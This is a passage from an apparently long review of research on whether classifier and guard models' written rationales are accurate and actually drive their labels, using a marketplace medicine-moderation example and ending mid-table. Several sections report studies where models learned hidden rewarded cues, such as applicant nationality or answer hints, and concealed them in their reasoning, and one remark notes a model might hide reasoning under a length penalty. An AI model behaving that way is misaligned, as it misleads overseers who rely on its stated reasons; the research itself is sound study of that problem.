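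In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models on 100 problems for each type of error. One false equation reduced the accuracy of Ministral 3B from 80% to 22% and that of Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. GPT 5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 98% to 99%. The small differences among the large models mean little with so few problems, but the gap between large and small models is clear.

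The published examples show three of the four outcomes. GPT-4o-mini used the false sum 42 + 14 = 54 and reached a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash labelled a false sum of $89 a typo and replaced it with $33. Given the same false sum, Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and used $33 without identifying the error.

Another example fits none of the four. The inserted text claimed that the author of a problem about squats thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B never used this equation, but it reinterpreted the problem and answered 60 instead of 45. So a false statement can lead to a wrong answer even when the model doesn't use it.

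The most favourable results come from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). The researchers interrupted the reasoning of nine open-weight models at five points. Their interventions included inserting a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. They sampled eight continuations each time and counted the model as having recovered if at least five were right. Most models recovered almost every time in maths, science and logic, although early interruptions did more harm than late ones.

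Von Recum and colleagues link recovery to expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, that's not right". In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewriting the earlier reasoning more assertively, without changing its content, halved the share and lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting a false fact did. This could matter for guard models, because a developer who edits training rationales to be short and confident may also remove the habit of checking.

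Recovery also takes time. After a false fact, seven of the nine models wrote between 11% and 21% more than they had originally.

This test was probably easier than moderation because it used only problems that all the models had already solved. A model can also often check an invented mathematical fact against the problem itself, but nothing in the ibuprofen message would help it check a claim about prescriptions. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found larger losses when the first step was wrong, with accuracy typically falling by 3.7% to 11.4%, mostly among open reasoning models such as those from DeepSeek and Qwen.

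### Easy questions, hard questions and unfamiliar facts

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, come closest to measuring the outcomes separately. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, introduced a mistake into one step of its rationale and made it continue. The table shows how often the mistake led to a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

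| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu conclude that models rely on their rationales more when a task is hard for them. But part of the increase on BIG-Bench Hard comes from faulty scoring of answers. Two people who read a random sample of Gemma's continuations put the rates at 0%, 15% and 24%. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a larger reasoning model, carried fewer mistakes through, although its results don't rise steadily with difficulty.

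The exam subjects are easier to compare because their questions all have four options and were given the same kinds of mistake. Gemma carried through 7.5% of mistakes in high-school psychology and 53.7% in a subject called "global facts". A claim about which medicines need a prescription is probably closer to a "global facts" question, since the classifier has either learned the fact or hasn't.

The study doesn't show how often models corrected mistakes and how often they ignored them. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the continuations that didn't carry the mistake through, but the share it classified as "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions.

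Their results for school maths also seem to contradict the earlier ones. Gemma 2 9B carried through only 3.9% of mistakes, yet the larger Gemma 2 27B answered just 12.1% of problems correctly in the test by Silver and colleagues. The type of mistake may explain much of this difference. Changing a number in a solution has no effect if the rest of the solution doesn't use it, and a large model asked to insert an error may choose a more damaging one. Some of the mistakes counted as "ignored" may therefore never have been able to change the answer.

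The effect of difficulty isn't settled either. In the same test by Silver and colleagues, models kept a larger share of their normal accuracy on competition maths than on school maths, though it's unclear why. For Command R7B, the shares were 31% and 12%.

### Do guard models' labels depend on their rationales?

Guard models usually choose between two labels, and many of the messages in their benchmarks are easy. The results above therefore suggest that mistakes in their reasoning would often leave the label unchanged. However, the main tests on guards check whether the label changes when the guard writes a different rationale, without inserting mistakes.

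In the study that introduced the label-only LeanGuard, Na had a reasoning guard write several rationales for each input. The majority label differed from the original label on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the guard's internal state at the point where it gives its label. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the rationale and at the label. Na concludes that the guard determines its label before it writes the rationale.

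The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems. A flat average can hide large changes if confidence rises for some inputs and falls for others. A confidence of 0.67 is also far from a settled decision, and the early reading came after the guard had started writing. Chegini and colleagues read the label probabilities directly and found that these could change greatly as a rationale went on.

In a later paper, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Na compared ResponseGuard, a new guard that writes no rationale, with a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard that reads both text and images. Two rationales sampled from the reasoning guard for the same input led to different labels in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. The length of a rationale was almost unrelated to whether the label was right (a correlation of −0.03).

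Agreement between rationales doesn't show that the label ignores them. They may agree because they are all sound. Suppose a guard's label depends entirely on its rationale, and each rationale independently contains a label-changing mistake with probability e. Two rationales then lead to different labels when exactly one contains such a mistake, which has probability

2e(1 − e).

For e = 0.0127, this is 2.5%, which matches Na's figure for text. So a guard that always follows its rationale but makes a decisive mistake in about 1 rationale in 80 would produce the same result as one that ignores its rationale and randomly changes its label equally often.

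Real guards are wrong more often than 1 time in 80, but that doesn't rule out dependence, because mistakes can repeat. A guard may state in every rationale that low-dose ibuprofen always needs a prescription. Its labels for the ibuprofen message would then all agree and be wrong because of that false statement. Resampling can't detect this kind of mistake. Correcting the sentence by hand and letting the guard continue would be a better test.

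Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, intervened inside a model instead of editing its text. They ran each question with and without a rationale, then replaced the model's internal states at the rationale's tokens with states from the run without one. If the answer depends on the rationale, its log-probability should drop. They compared this drop, D, with the drop C from replacing the states at an equal number of other tokens:

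influence = max(0, D − C) / (D + C).

If D is 3 and C is 1, the influence is 0.5. Influence was zero on both factual questions, at most 0.125 on three arithmetic problems, and 0, 0.37 and 0.56 on three logic problems. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call low influence "bypass", meaning that the model reaches its answer without relying on the rationale.

This is weak evidence about guards, because the main test used eight prompts and a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. An influence score of zero also doesn't prove that the rationale had no effect. If D and C are both 3, replacing the rationale's states makes the answer much less likely, but the score is still zero because replacing other states lowers it just as much. The pattern does at least agree with Lanham and colleagues' finding that answers depend more on the rationale in logic questions than in simple factual ones.

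### What dependence costs and what it gains

If a guard's label doesn't depend on its rationale, a false statement in the rationale can't change the label. But writing a sound rationale can't improve the label either, although training on rationales may have done so. Suppose the label follows the rationale on a share d of messages and would be the same without it on the rest. Then

accuracy = (1 − d) × A + d × B,

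where A is the accuracy on messages where the label ignores the rationale and B is the accuracy on messages where it follows it. With d = 0.05 and A = 82%, raising B from 60% to 95% raises overall accuracy only from 80.9% to 82.7%. With d = 0.8, the same improvement raises it from 64.4% to 92.4%. A developer who makes labels depend more on rationales therefore has more reason to check the facts in them.

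d probably varies between messages. Na's resampling changed more labels for images, which were harder for the guard to classify, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that dependence often grows with difficulty. A guard might therefore ignore its rationale when a message obviously offers amoxicillin, but follow it when a message about ibuprofen is borderline.

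## Factual accuracy of rationales behind correct labels

Accuracy, F1 and calibration don't reveal a false sentence behind a correct label. To find such errors, somebody has to grade the sentences.

### Better answers, worse explanations

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) graded the rationales of a model that answers exam questions for American doctors. Each question has a short list of options, so the task resembles classification with a rationale. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two rationales for each of 10,178 training questions. The researchers kept only rationales that ended in the correct option and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them. For 4.3% of the rationales, the researchers showed the teacher the answer first because it kept getting the question wrong.

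They then split one rationale per test question into steps. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each step as correct, wrong or uncertain. Its input contained only the question, the correct answer and that step, so a persuasive overall argument couldn't influence its judgement. They instructed it to ignore tone, fluency and confidence and to decide only whether the medical content was false. The last row of the table excludes the uncertain steps.

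| Qwen3-8B on 1,273 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy of the most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Steps judged false | 30.6% | 50.3% |

The teacher's own rationales were much more accurate, with 17.3% of steps judged false. In one example, the student picks the right option both before and after training, but after training it confuses an impaired ability to dilute with an impaired ability to concentrate.

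The share of false steps also rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%, on the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, so wrong answers don't explain the overall increase.

The increase occurred because the trained model wrote more false steps per question (up from about 2.4 to 3.2) and far fewer correct ones (down from 5.6 to 3.2).

Two clinicians also graded 450 steps, 150 each from the original model, the trained model and the teacher, without knowing which model had written them. After the grades were weighted to match the full set of steps, one clinician judged 22.8% of the original model's steps and 35.8% of the trained model's to be false, and the other judged 23.7% and 36.6% to be false. This increase of about 13 points is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the 20 points from Kimi's grading. The clinicians gave the same grade to 81.6% of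 the steps, so even experts often disagree about whether a step is false.

### Could the judge be at fault?

Jiang and colleagues tested several ways Kimi might have produced the gap. They used the first 500 questions, on which the average increase per question was 16.0 points.

- The original model often wrote numbered lists and the trained one wrote smoother prose. When Kimi rewrote each in the other's style and judged the results, the gap was 18.6 points.
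- Cutting both sets of rationales into blocks with a fixed number of words gave a gap of 15.2 points.
- Hiding the correct answer from the judge gave a gap of 14.2 points.

The last test weakened one result. Among steps that propose or weigh possible diagnoses, the error rate had risen from 31.1% to 61.8% when the judge was shown the answer, but it rose only from 33.2% to 43.3% when the answer was hidden. A judge that is shown the answer probably marks some reasonable alternative diagnoses as false.

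Two smaller judges also found more errors after training, but they left more than half of the steps ungraded. If all the ungraded steps were correct, the gaps would shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points, so these judges add little evidence. The clinicians' grades are the strongest evidence that the effect is real. The researchers trained each student only once, so it isn't known how much the size of the effect would vary between runs.

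### Other teachers, students and subjects

The researchers repeated the test with other students and subjects. The first five rows below each use 500 medical questions, and accuracy is based on one answer per question.

| Student and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False steps before | False steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
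| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, school science | 92.6% | 94.6% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths | 92.4% | 92.6% | 6.7% | 11.3% |

Larger students had smaller increases in their share of false steps. A weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, also caused a smaller increase, raising the 8-billion-parameter student's share to 41.1%, but it raised the student's accuracy with 64 answers to only 78.8%.

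Jiang and colleagues argue that the risk arises when a short answer places few limits on a detailed rationale and the student is good enough to copy an expert's manner without having the expert's knowledge. School science fits this account because its rationales are short and closely tied to the answer. Mistral fits less clearly. The researchers think it was weak enough to learn real medical knowledge from the teacher, but Kimi rated 14.9% of Mistral's steps after training as uncertain. If all of those were false, Mistral's error rate would be about 57%, no better than before training. In school maths the errors did increase, but the teacher's steps were already worse than the student's.

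Rationales written by a teacher that had seen the answer did a surprising amount of harm. They made up only 4.3% of the training data, but when the researchers left them out, the average gap fell by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that models learn poorly from such rationales, and the GuardReasoner rationales are of the same kind. Jiang and colleagues didn't audit a moderation model, though. Moderation might be more like school science, since a claim about what a message offers is easy to check against the message, although a claim about which medicines need a prescription is more like a medical fact.

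### Why a correct label guarantees so little

A label can reveal an error only in a decisive step. Suppose a rationale about a marketplace message contains two decisive statements, each false 5% of the time, and five others, each false 30% of the time. If the errors are independent and the label is right only when both decisive statements are true, the share of rationales with no false statement is

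0.95² × 0.7⁵ ≈ 15%.

Keeping only rationales with the right label removes every decisive error, but the share rises only to 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

Accuracy can also improve without any new knowledge. In the medical study, training corrected the vote among 64 answers on 159 questions and made it wrong on 40 that it had previously got right. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the original model's second most common answer, so training had to shift only some of the votes. A true explanation, however, needs the right facts about symptoms, tests and competing diagnoses.

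The trained model's false steps were not just justifications for an answer it had already chosen. Jiang and colleagues measured the probability of the model's eventual answer before it had written anything. This probability fell from 0.75 before training to 0.64 after, so the trained model was less committed to its answer at the start.

Guessing is another way to reach a correct label through bad reasoning. In *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, Schumann and Riezler (2025) collected rationales that reached the correct option on maths questions, then used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the whole argument was sound. On a set of algebra questions, GPT-4.1 accepted 47.0% of the rationales from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 81.5% from one with 8 billion. On harder competition problems, it accepted 63.3% of the larger model's rationales.

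GPT-4.1 judged rationales more strictly than the human graders did. It agreed with them on 97% of 200 rationales, and in all six disagreements it rejected a rationale that the human had accepted. One of these six rationales called the sum of two prices their "average" and then correctly halved it.

The faulty arguments were concentrated on questions that the model couldn't really solve. Schumann and Riezler estimate the probability that a model does better than guessing on a question with m options. If it gets k of G attempts right, and every success rate μ was equally likely beforehand, then

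P(solvable) = P(μ > 1/m), where μ follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + G − k) distribution.

If a model answers a question correctly in four of eight attempts, the probability that its accuracy is above chance is 98% when the question has five options but only 50% when it has two, assuming a uniform prior on accuracy. A classifier that labels a borderline message correctly half the time may therefore be guessing, and its rationales for the correct attempts deserve little trust.

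Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse by strongly rewarding lucky guesses. If only one attempt in 32 is correct, it scores 1 − 1/32 ≈ 0.97 above the group average, though it was probably lucky. Schumann and Riezler multiply this score by P(solvable), which is about 0.006 in this case with five answer options. In tests on the smaller Llama model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of sound rationales among correct answers from 47.0% to 63.7% on the algebra questions and from 45.7% to 46.3% on the competition problems. Their version raised it to 65.0% and 50.0%, respectively. Rewarding only the answer therefore doesn't always make rationales worse, as these gains show. Imitating a teacher did make them worse in medicine, but the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

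### Checking steps automatically

Few developers can pay clinicians or pharmacists to read every rationale, so most need software to do it. Giving the software the correct answer doesn't seem to help much. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested how well four models found faulty steps with and without the correct answer. Having the answer made no statistically significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and only a tiny one in the twelfth. A correct final answer can also lead a checker to miss faulty reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a model that solved the problem itself, confirmed the final answer and then missed that the steps it was grading were in scrambled order.

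A step can also be hard to judge because it follows logically from an earlier mistake. If a rationale falsely states that low-dose ibuprofen needs a prescription, the next step, "so the second condition holds", is a valid inference from a false premise. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call this an accumulation error. Models that saw the whole solution to a school maths problem rarely caught these errors. Llama 3.1 70B found 12% of them and GPT-4o found 13%.

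In their method, a model first lists each step's premises, meaning the earlier steps it relies on. The model then checks the step's calculations in isolation and its logic against those premises alone. Finally, a program marks any otherwise correct step that has a faulty premise as an accumulation error. The method raised detection of these errors to 58% for Llama and 45% for GPT-4o.

The paper reports an overall gain of 6 to 16 points in identifying errors, but the smallest Llama model fell from 60.2% to 54.9% on competition maths. The method also causes more false alarms. On correct solutions to competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%.

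Following the links between steps can also spread a false alarm. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagnosis tool that finds premises in the same way and checks facts through web searches and logic with a theorem-proving program. On 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 rationales, the tool found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right.

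About 44% of the tool's false alarms were on steps that depended on an earlier one it had misjudged. In one rationale, it rejected the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers, because its search had returned a similar but different claim. It then flagged 18 steps in a row. Chen and colleagues chose to favour catching errors over avoiding false alarms, and their interface lets a reader trace a run of flags back to its source. The percentages are rough because they come from only 13 rationales, and the share of correct flags ranged from 5% to 79% between rationales.

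Tests of these checkers can be too easy if researchers insert the errors themselves. Using its own premises, GPT-4o classified 86.7% of steps correctly in school maths solutions with inserted errors, but 65.2% in solutions with natural errors. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier that read each step separately and used only word frequencies found the inserted error in all 311 runs of one AI agent. It gave the most weight to common words such as "already", "so" and "now". A checker can evidently learn a shortcut too, so a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that it compares steps.

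People still need to check the items that an auditing model flags. *RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset of questions about long-running conversations, comes with an audit of its labels and reasoning. When people read the flagged items, they confirmed a defect in half to three quarters of them, depending on the group. The auditing model's first instructions were also faulty, and correcting them removed hundreds of serious flags.

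### Who a false rationale harms

A reader who relies on the rationale may learn something false. A moderator who reads that amoxicillin is a painkiller could apply that belief to the next message, even though the flag on this one was right. The reader may not be able to detect the error from the wording. In the medical study, cautious words such as "may" and "probably" were about as common after training as before, although many more steps were false.

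A false rationale could also mislead people who review appeals. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) reports a human audit of 42 rationales that researchers had corrupted in a question-answering experiment. In 13 cases, a model acting as verifier marked a correct answer as unsupported because of the corrupted rationale. In another 16, it still accepted the output as supported. Reviewers might similarly reinstate an illegal offer of amoxicillin because the stated reason is wrong, or approve a false reason because it sounds convincing. A seller who receives a false explanation also can't tell which rule they broke.

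The third risk is to a later model trained on the rationales. If a developer trained it only on the medical student's rationales with correct answers, the share of false steps would fall from 50.3% to 40.5%, still more than twice the teacher's 17.3%. Experiments with deliberately corrupted training rationales suggest that the later model's labels might suffer little on familiar inputs. But a rationale about a licensed pharmacy's advertisement might include the false claim that low-dose ibuprofen needs a prescription. The rationale would pass the filter because the seller has a licence and the label, "no flag", is still right. A model that learns the claim may then flag a private seller who offers the same tablets legally.

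## What evidence separates reasoning from pattern matching

Whether a classifier is reasoning depends on what "reasoning" means, and three meanings matter here.

| Meaning | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels track the rule | The label is right even when surface cues point the other way | Change the cue and the rule separately, and compare the labels |
| Labels depend on the text | The label changes if the decisive steps in the rationale change | Edit or swap the rationale and let the model answer |
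| Internal computation follows the rule | The model's internal states check the rule's conditions | Trace or alter those states |

A model's answers can follow a rule without depending on a written argument. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any of these bits changes the answer, so no single bit works as a cue. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a training scheme that starts with every intermediate step written out and then removes the steps in stages. With eight relevant bits, this takes three stages, after which the model follows the rule in a single pass, with no written steps.

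Right answers don't prove that the model computes the rule internally. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, reports evidence that models don't follow one general procedure when they do arithmetic. They combine the outputs of many narrow pattern detectors, which researchers call a "bag of heuristics". A moderation classifier could similarly combine dozens of weak cues that almost always agree with the rule.

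A model's written reasoning can also misdescribe its computation. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that Anthropic traced the internal computation of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. On one problem, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the trace showed that it had guessed.

Which meaning of "reasoning" matters depends on what the user needs. A marketplace that only wants correct flags needs labels that follow the rule. If its moderators also want to fix wrong labels by correcting the rationale, the labels must depend on what the rationale says. The model's internal computation matters most for inputs that nobody has tested.

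### Crossing the cue with the rule

A contrast pair varies whether the rule is met. A fuller test also varies whether the cue appears, without changing the correct label, which gives four kinds of message. In this example, the cue is "message me" and all four messages come from private accounts.

| Cue | Rule | Message | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Met | "Unopened box of amoxicillin, £15, message me." | flag |
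| Absent | Met | "Amoxicillin for sale, £15, collect from Mill Road." | flag |
| Present | Not met | "I left my amoxicillin on the number 14 bus. If you find it, message me." | no flag |
| Absent | Not met | "Does amoxicillin need to go in the fridge?" | no flag |

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 messages and the cue agrees with the rule in 90% of them. The next table shows how many messages three imaginary classifiers label correctly. The first looks only for the cue. The second applies the rule but makes random mistakes on 10% of messages. The third mostly applies the rule but also relies on the cue.

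| Type of message | Number | Cue only | Rule with random mistakes | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present, rule met | 450 | 450 | 405 | 441 |
| Cue absent, rule not met | 450 | 450 | 405 | 441 |
| Cue present, rule not met | 50 | 0 | 45 | 35 |
| Cue absent, rule met | 50 | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| All messages | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 957 |

The keyword matcher and the classifier that applies the rule both score 90% overall. On the 100 messages where the keyword and the rule conflict, the matcher scores 0%, while the classifier that applies the rule still scores 90%. A mixture of the two has the best overall score, 95.7%, but scores only 75% on the conflicting messages.

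The share of messages flagged in each group gives a separate measure of how much the cue and the rule affect the label:

effect of the rule = average change in the flag rate when the rule goes from not met to met

effect of the cue = average change in the flag rate when the cue goes from absent to present.

The mixture flags 98% of messages that meet the rule and contain the cue, 80% of those that only meet the rule, 30% of those that only contain the cue, and 2% of those that do neither. The effect of the rule is therefore ((98 − 30) + (80 − 2)) / 2 = 73 points, and the effect of the cue is ((98 − 80) + (30 − 2)) / 2 = 23 points. For the matcher, the effect of the rule is 0 points and the effect of the cue is 100 points.

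A real test needs more conflicting messages than this, because a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way with 100 messages and about 3 points with 800.

The training data also need some messages on which the cue and the rule conflict, or a failure would be weak evidence about the training method. If the two agree on 90% of messages, the rule predicts the training labels better than the cue does, so a model that still follows the cue has missed something it could have learned.

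This design tests only cues that somebody has thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. A language model reads 30 inputs and suggests features that might affect the decision. Software then adds or removes each feature and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. They tested seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In one case, adding a sentence that said a loan applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, or about 93 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. When the decision changed, the model gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses.

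Nobody had trained these models to have such biases, so unstated cues also affect models outside artificial experiments. The effects are small, though, and a third of the biases found had confidence intervals that included zero. A marketplace could use the same method to look for cues such as emojis or poor spelling.

### Four versions of one model

The crossed test shows whether a classifier tracks the rule. To learn whether rationales are the reason, a researcher would train four versions of one base model on the same messages and labels:

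- **Labels only.**
- **Sound rationales.** The teacher writes them without seeing the labels, and someone checks the facts.
- **Rationales with slips.** Each sound rationale gains one false statement that doesn't affect the label, such as calling amoxicillin a painkiller.
- **Shuffled rationales.** Each message gets a rationale written for another message with the same label.

Shuffling rationales among messages with the same label removes each argument's connection to its message but keeps the conclusion and the total amount of text the same. This controls for any benefit that extra text alone might bring. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the gains from giving models part of a rationale came mainly from its relevant content, not from its length or general style. If that also holds for training, a classifier trained on shuffled rationales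 should do worse than one trained on sound ones.

The researcher would tune each version separately and repeat each training run several times. The table shows five possible patterns, using invented accuracy figures for the conflicting messages.

| Labels only | Sound | Slips | Shuffled | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | All four versions follow the cue |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Labels alone teach the rule |
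| 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Extra text helps, whatever it says |
| 40% | 80% | 79% | 40% | Relevant arguments help, and small factual errors do little harm |
| 40% | 80% | 55% | 40% | Relevant arguments help, but only if the facts are right |

Running the rationale-trained classifiers with and without their rationales would show whether any gain comes from the training or from writing the rationales out. The factual errors also need a second test, using messages whose classification would depend on the false statement. For example, if the error was about whether ibuprofen needs a prescription, the test could use private offers of ibuprofen.

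No published study of guard models seems to have used this whole design. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) ran part of it on artificial data. They trained small transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training data included individual facts about every entity, but its multi-step questions used only 90% of the entities. The test questions used the other 10%.

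| Task with unfamiliar entities | Answers right, trained on answers only | Answers right, trained with steps | Written steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Sort three | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| Follow a chain of two links | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% | 93% |

Every model answered perfectly on familiar entities, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference between the two kinds of training. The steps made a large difference when each one depended on the last. On the final task, the models wrote mostly correct steps but still gave wrong answers, so correct steps don't guarantee a correct answer. However, that task requires searching through all the entities, while a moderation classifier only has to check one message.

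### Loan decisions based on nationality

Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to classify fictional loan applicants using a hidden cue. Each applicant had an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. They prompted the model to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay $5,000, write out its reasoning and then recommend "approve" or "reject". But they instead rewarded the model for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans.

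A recommendation that matched this rule earned up to 2 points. The right format and a valid answer earned up to half a point each. No part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

The model learned the hidden rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually only in a summary of the application.

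The rationales changed to suit the decision. One pair of applications differed only in the applicant's nationality. In both, a 65-year-old man spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called this "a minor concern" when he was Canadian, but wrote that the risk of default was relatively high when he was American.

Arditi and colleagues then tested whether the recommendation depended on the written rationale. They took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, kept the rationale and had the model give its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so they depended mostly on the rationale, even though the rationale left out the real reason. The recommendations also followed the rewarded rule almost perfectly and did not follow the rule in the prompt, so a finding that labels track a rule is only informative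 if the researcher specifies which rule.

The researchers tried other hidden rules, based on gender, age, occupation, education and net income. The model learned nearly all of them but seldom gave the attribute as a reason, except for net income. Even that exception is doubtful, because when the reward favoured applicants who spent more than they earned, the model dismissed a $940 deficit as "not significant" but wrote that a $90 surplus left very little room for more debt. GPT-4o-mini counted both kinds of argument as using net income, and because it judged the rationales one at a time, it could not detect the inconsistency between them.

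This was preliminary work on one chat model, whose earlier training may have made it reluctant to mention nationality. The cue also predicted the reward perfectly, which would be rare in moderation data. But Singhal and Kumar found a similar result in *Believe it or Not*. They trained a Google model with 1 billion parameters to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions. It scored 98% with hints and 38% without them, and never mentioned a hint in its reasoning.

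### Did the loan model need its rationale?

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) argues that much of the text in such rationales is left over from training, because a reward reinforces the whole rationale, including parts that did not contribute to it. Mentioning nationality might help at first, but it stops increasing the reward once the model can use nationality directly when it gives its recommendation. The reward also does not discourage the model from continuing to write about income and job stability.

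One pattern in the loan experiments supports this account. After training, the model usually openly used an attribute more often if doing so had tended to go with correct answers before training, and less often if it had tended to go with wrong ones.

Arditi tested this more directly by making the trained model give its recommendation without first writing a rationale. It followed the hidden rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* concludes that the model can work out the recommendation internally "most of the time".

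That is a generous reading, because about half the applicants were Canadian and guessing would score 50%. If the model knew the answer in a share k of cases and guessed in the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1.

This gives k = 47% for the first prompt and 63% for the second. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar format, as the post suggests, but the results don't show that the rationale was useless.

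In a comment on the original post, the writer Gwern gives a different reason to question the 85% figure. Gwern argues that the model decides on the basis of nationality before it writes, then uses its rationale as a stored copy of that decision. On this account, the model relies on the copy because a long, one-sided argument is easier to read than a single word in the application, and because the copy was always reliable during training. Swapping the nationality creates a conflict between the application and the rationale that never occurred in training. With longer training, more noise or more varied tasks, Gwern expects the model to read the keyword directly, since the keyword can't mislead it the way a badly written rationale can.

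Arditi agreed with much of this and ran two more tests. In the first, the model could add to the old rationale after the applicant's nationality changed, and 75% of recommendations stayed the same. In one case, the model added a sentence about the applicant's relatively high income and switched from rejection to acceptance. In the second test, Arditi deleted the second half of each rationale and let the model write a new ending, and only 37% of recommendations stayed the same. Nationality therefore seems to keep influencing the text as the model writes, and the recommendation follows the argument written up to that point. Neither test shows what longer training would do.

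Gwern also proposed swapping rationales during training, which would reward the model for ignoring them. Nobody seems to have tried this on the loan model, but a broader study gives some evidence on the prediction. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, with rewards only for the final answer. They cut each rationale off after every token and measured

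importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T),

where pₖ is the probability of the final answer after k tokens, p_T is its probability after the whole rationale, and JS is a measure of the difference between them. The importance of the rationale fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. Where it ended up low, and the text alone revealed little about the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

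These results fit Gwern's prediction for tasks that don't need written steps. On the tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the importance of the rationale reliably increased. A low score can also occur when the first few words of a rationale determine the answer, because pₖ then equals p_T for almost every k and the average is close to zero, even though the model needed those words.

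Pengmei and colleagues found the opposite change. Early in training, their models often gave the right answer after skipping or contradicting the steps, and later the steps and answers agreed. But they trained the models to reproduce correct steps, whereas the loan model's reward did not depend on its reasoning. Longer training may therefore increase or reduce a model's dependence on its written reasoning, according to what the training rewards.

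One commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that a length penalty would remove most of the unused text. The post's author agrees but warns that the model might learn to hide reasoning in fewer words. A length penalty could still be a useful experiment for a moderation classifier. If the rationale disappeared and accuracy on the conflicting messages stayed the same, the classifier didn't need to write it.

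### Three scores for the same rationales

A rationale is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the label. Many studies test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a professor's suggested answer. They select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, then check whether the rationale mentions the hint.

Faithfulness results depend heavily on who or what does the checking. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic scorers to the same 10,276 rationales from 12 models.

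| Scorer | What it looks for | Rationales scored as faithful |
|---|---|---|
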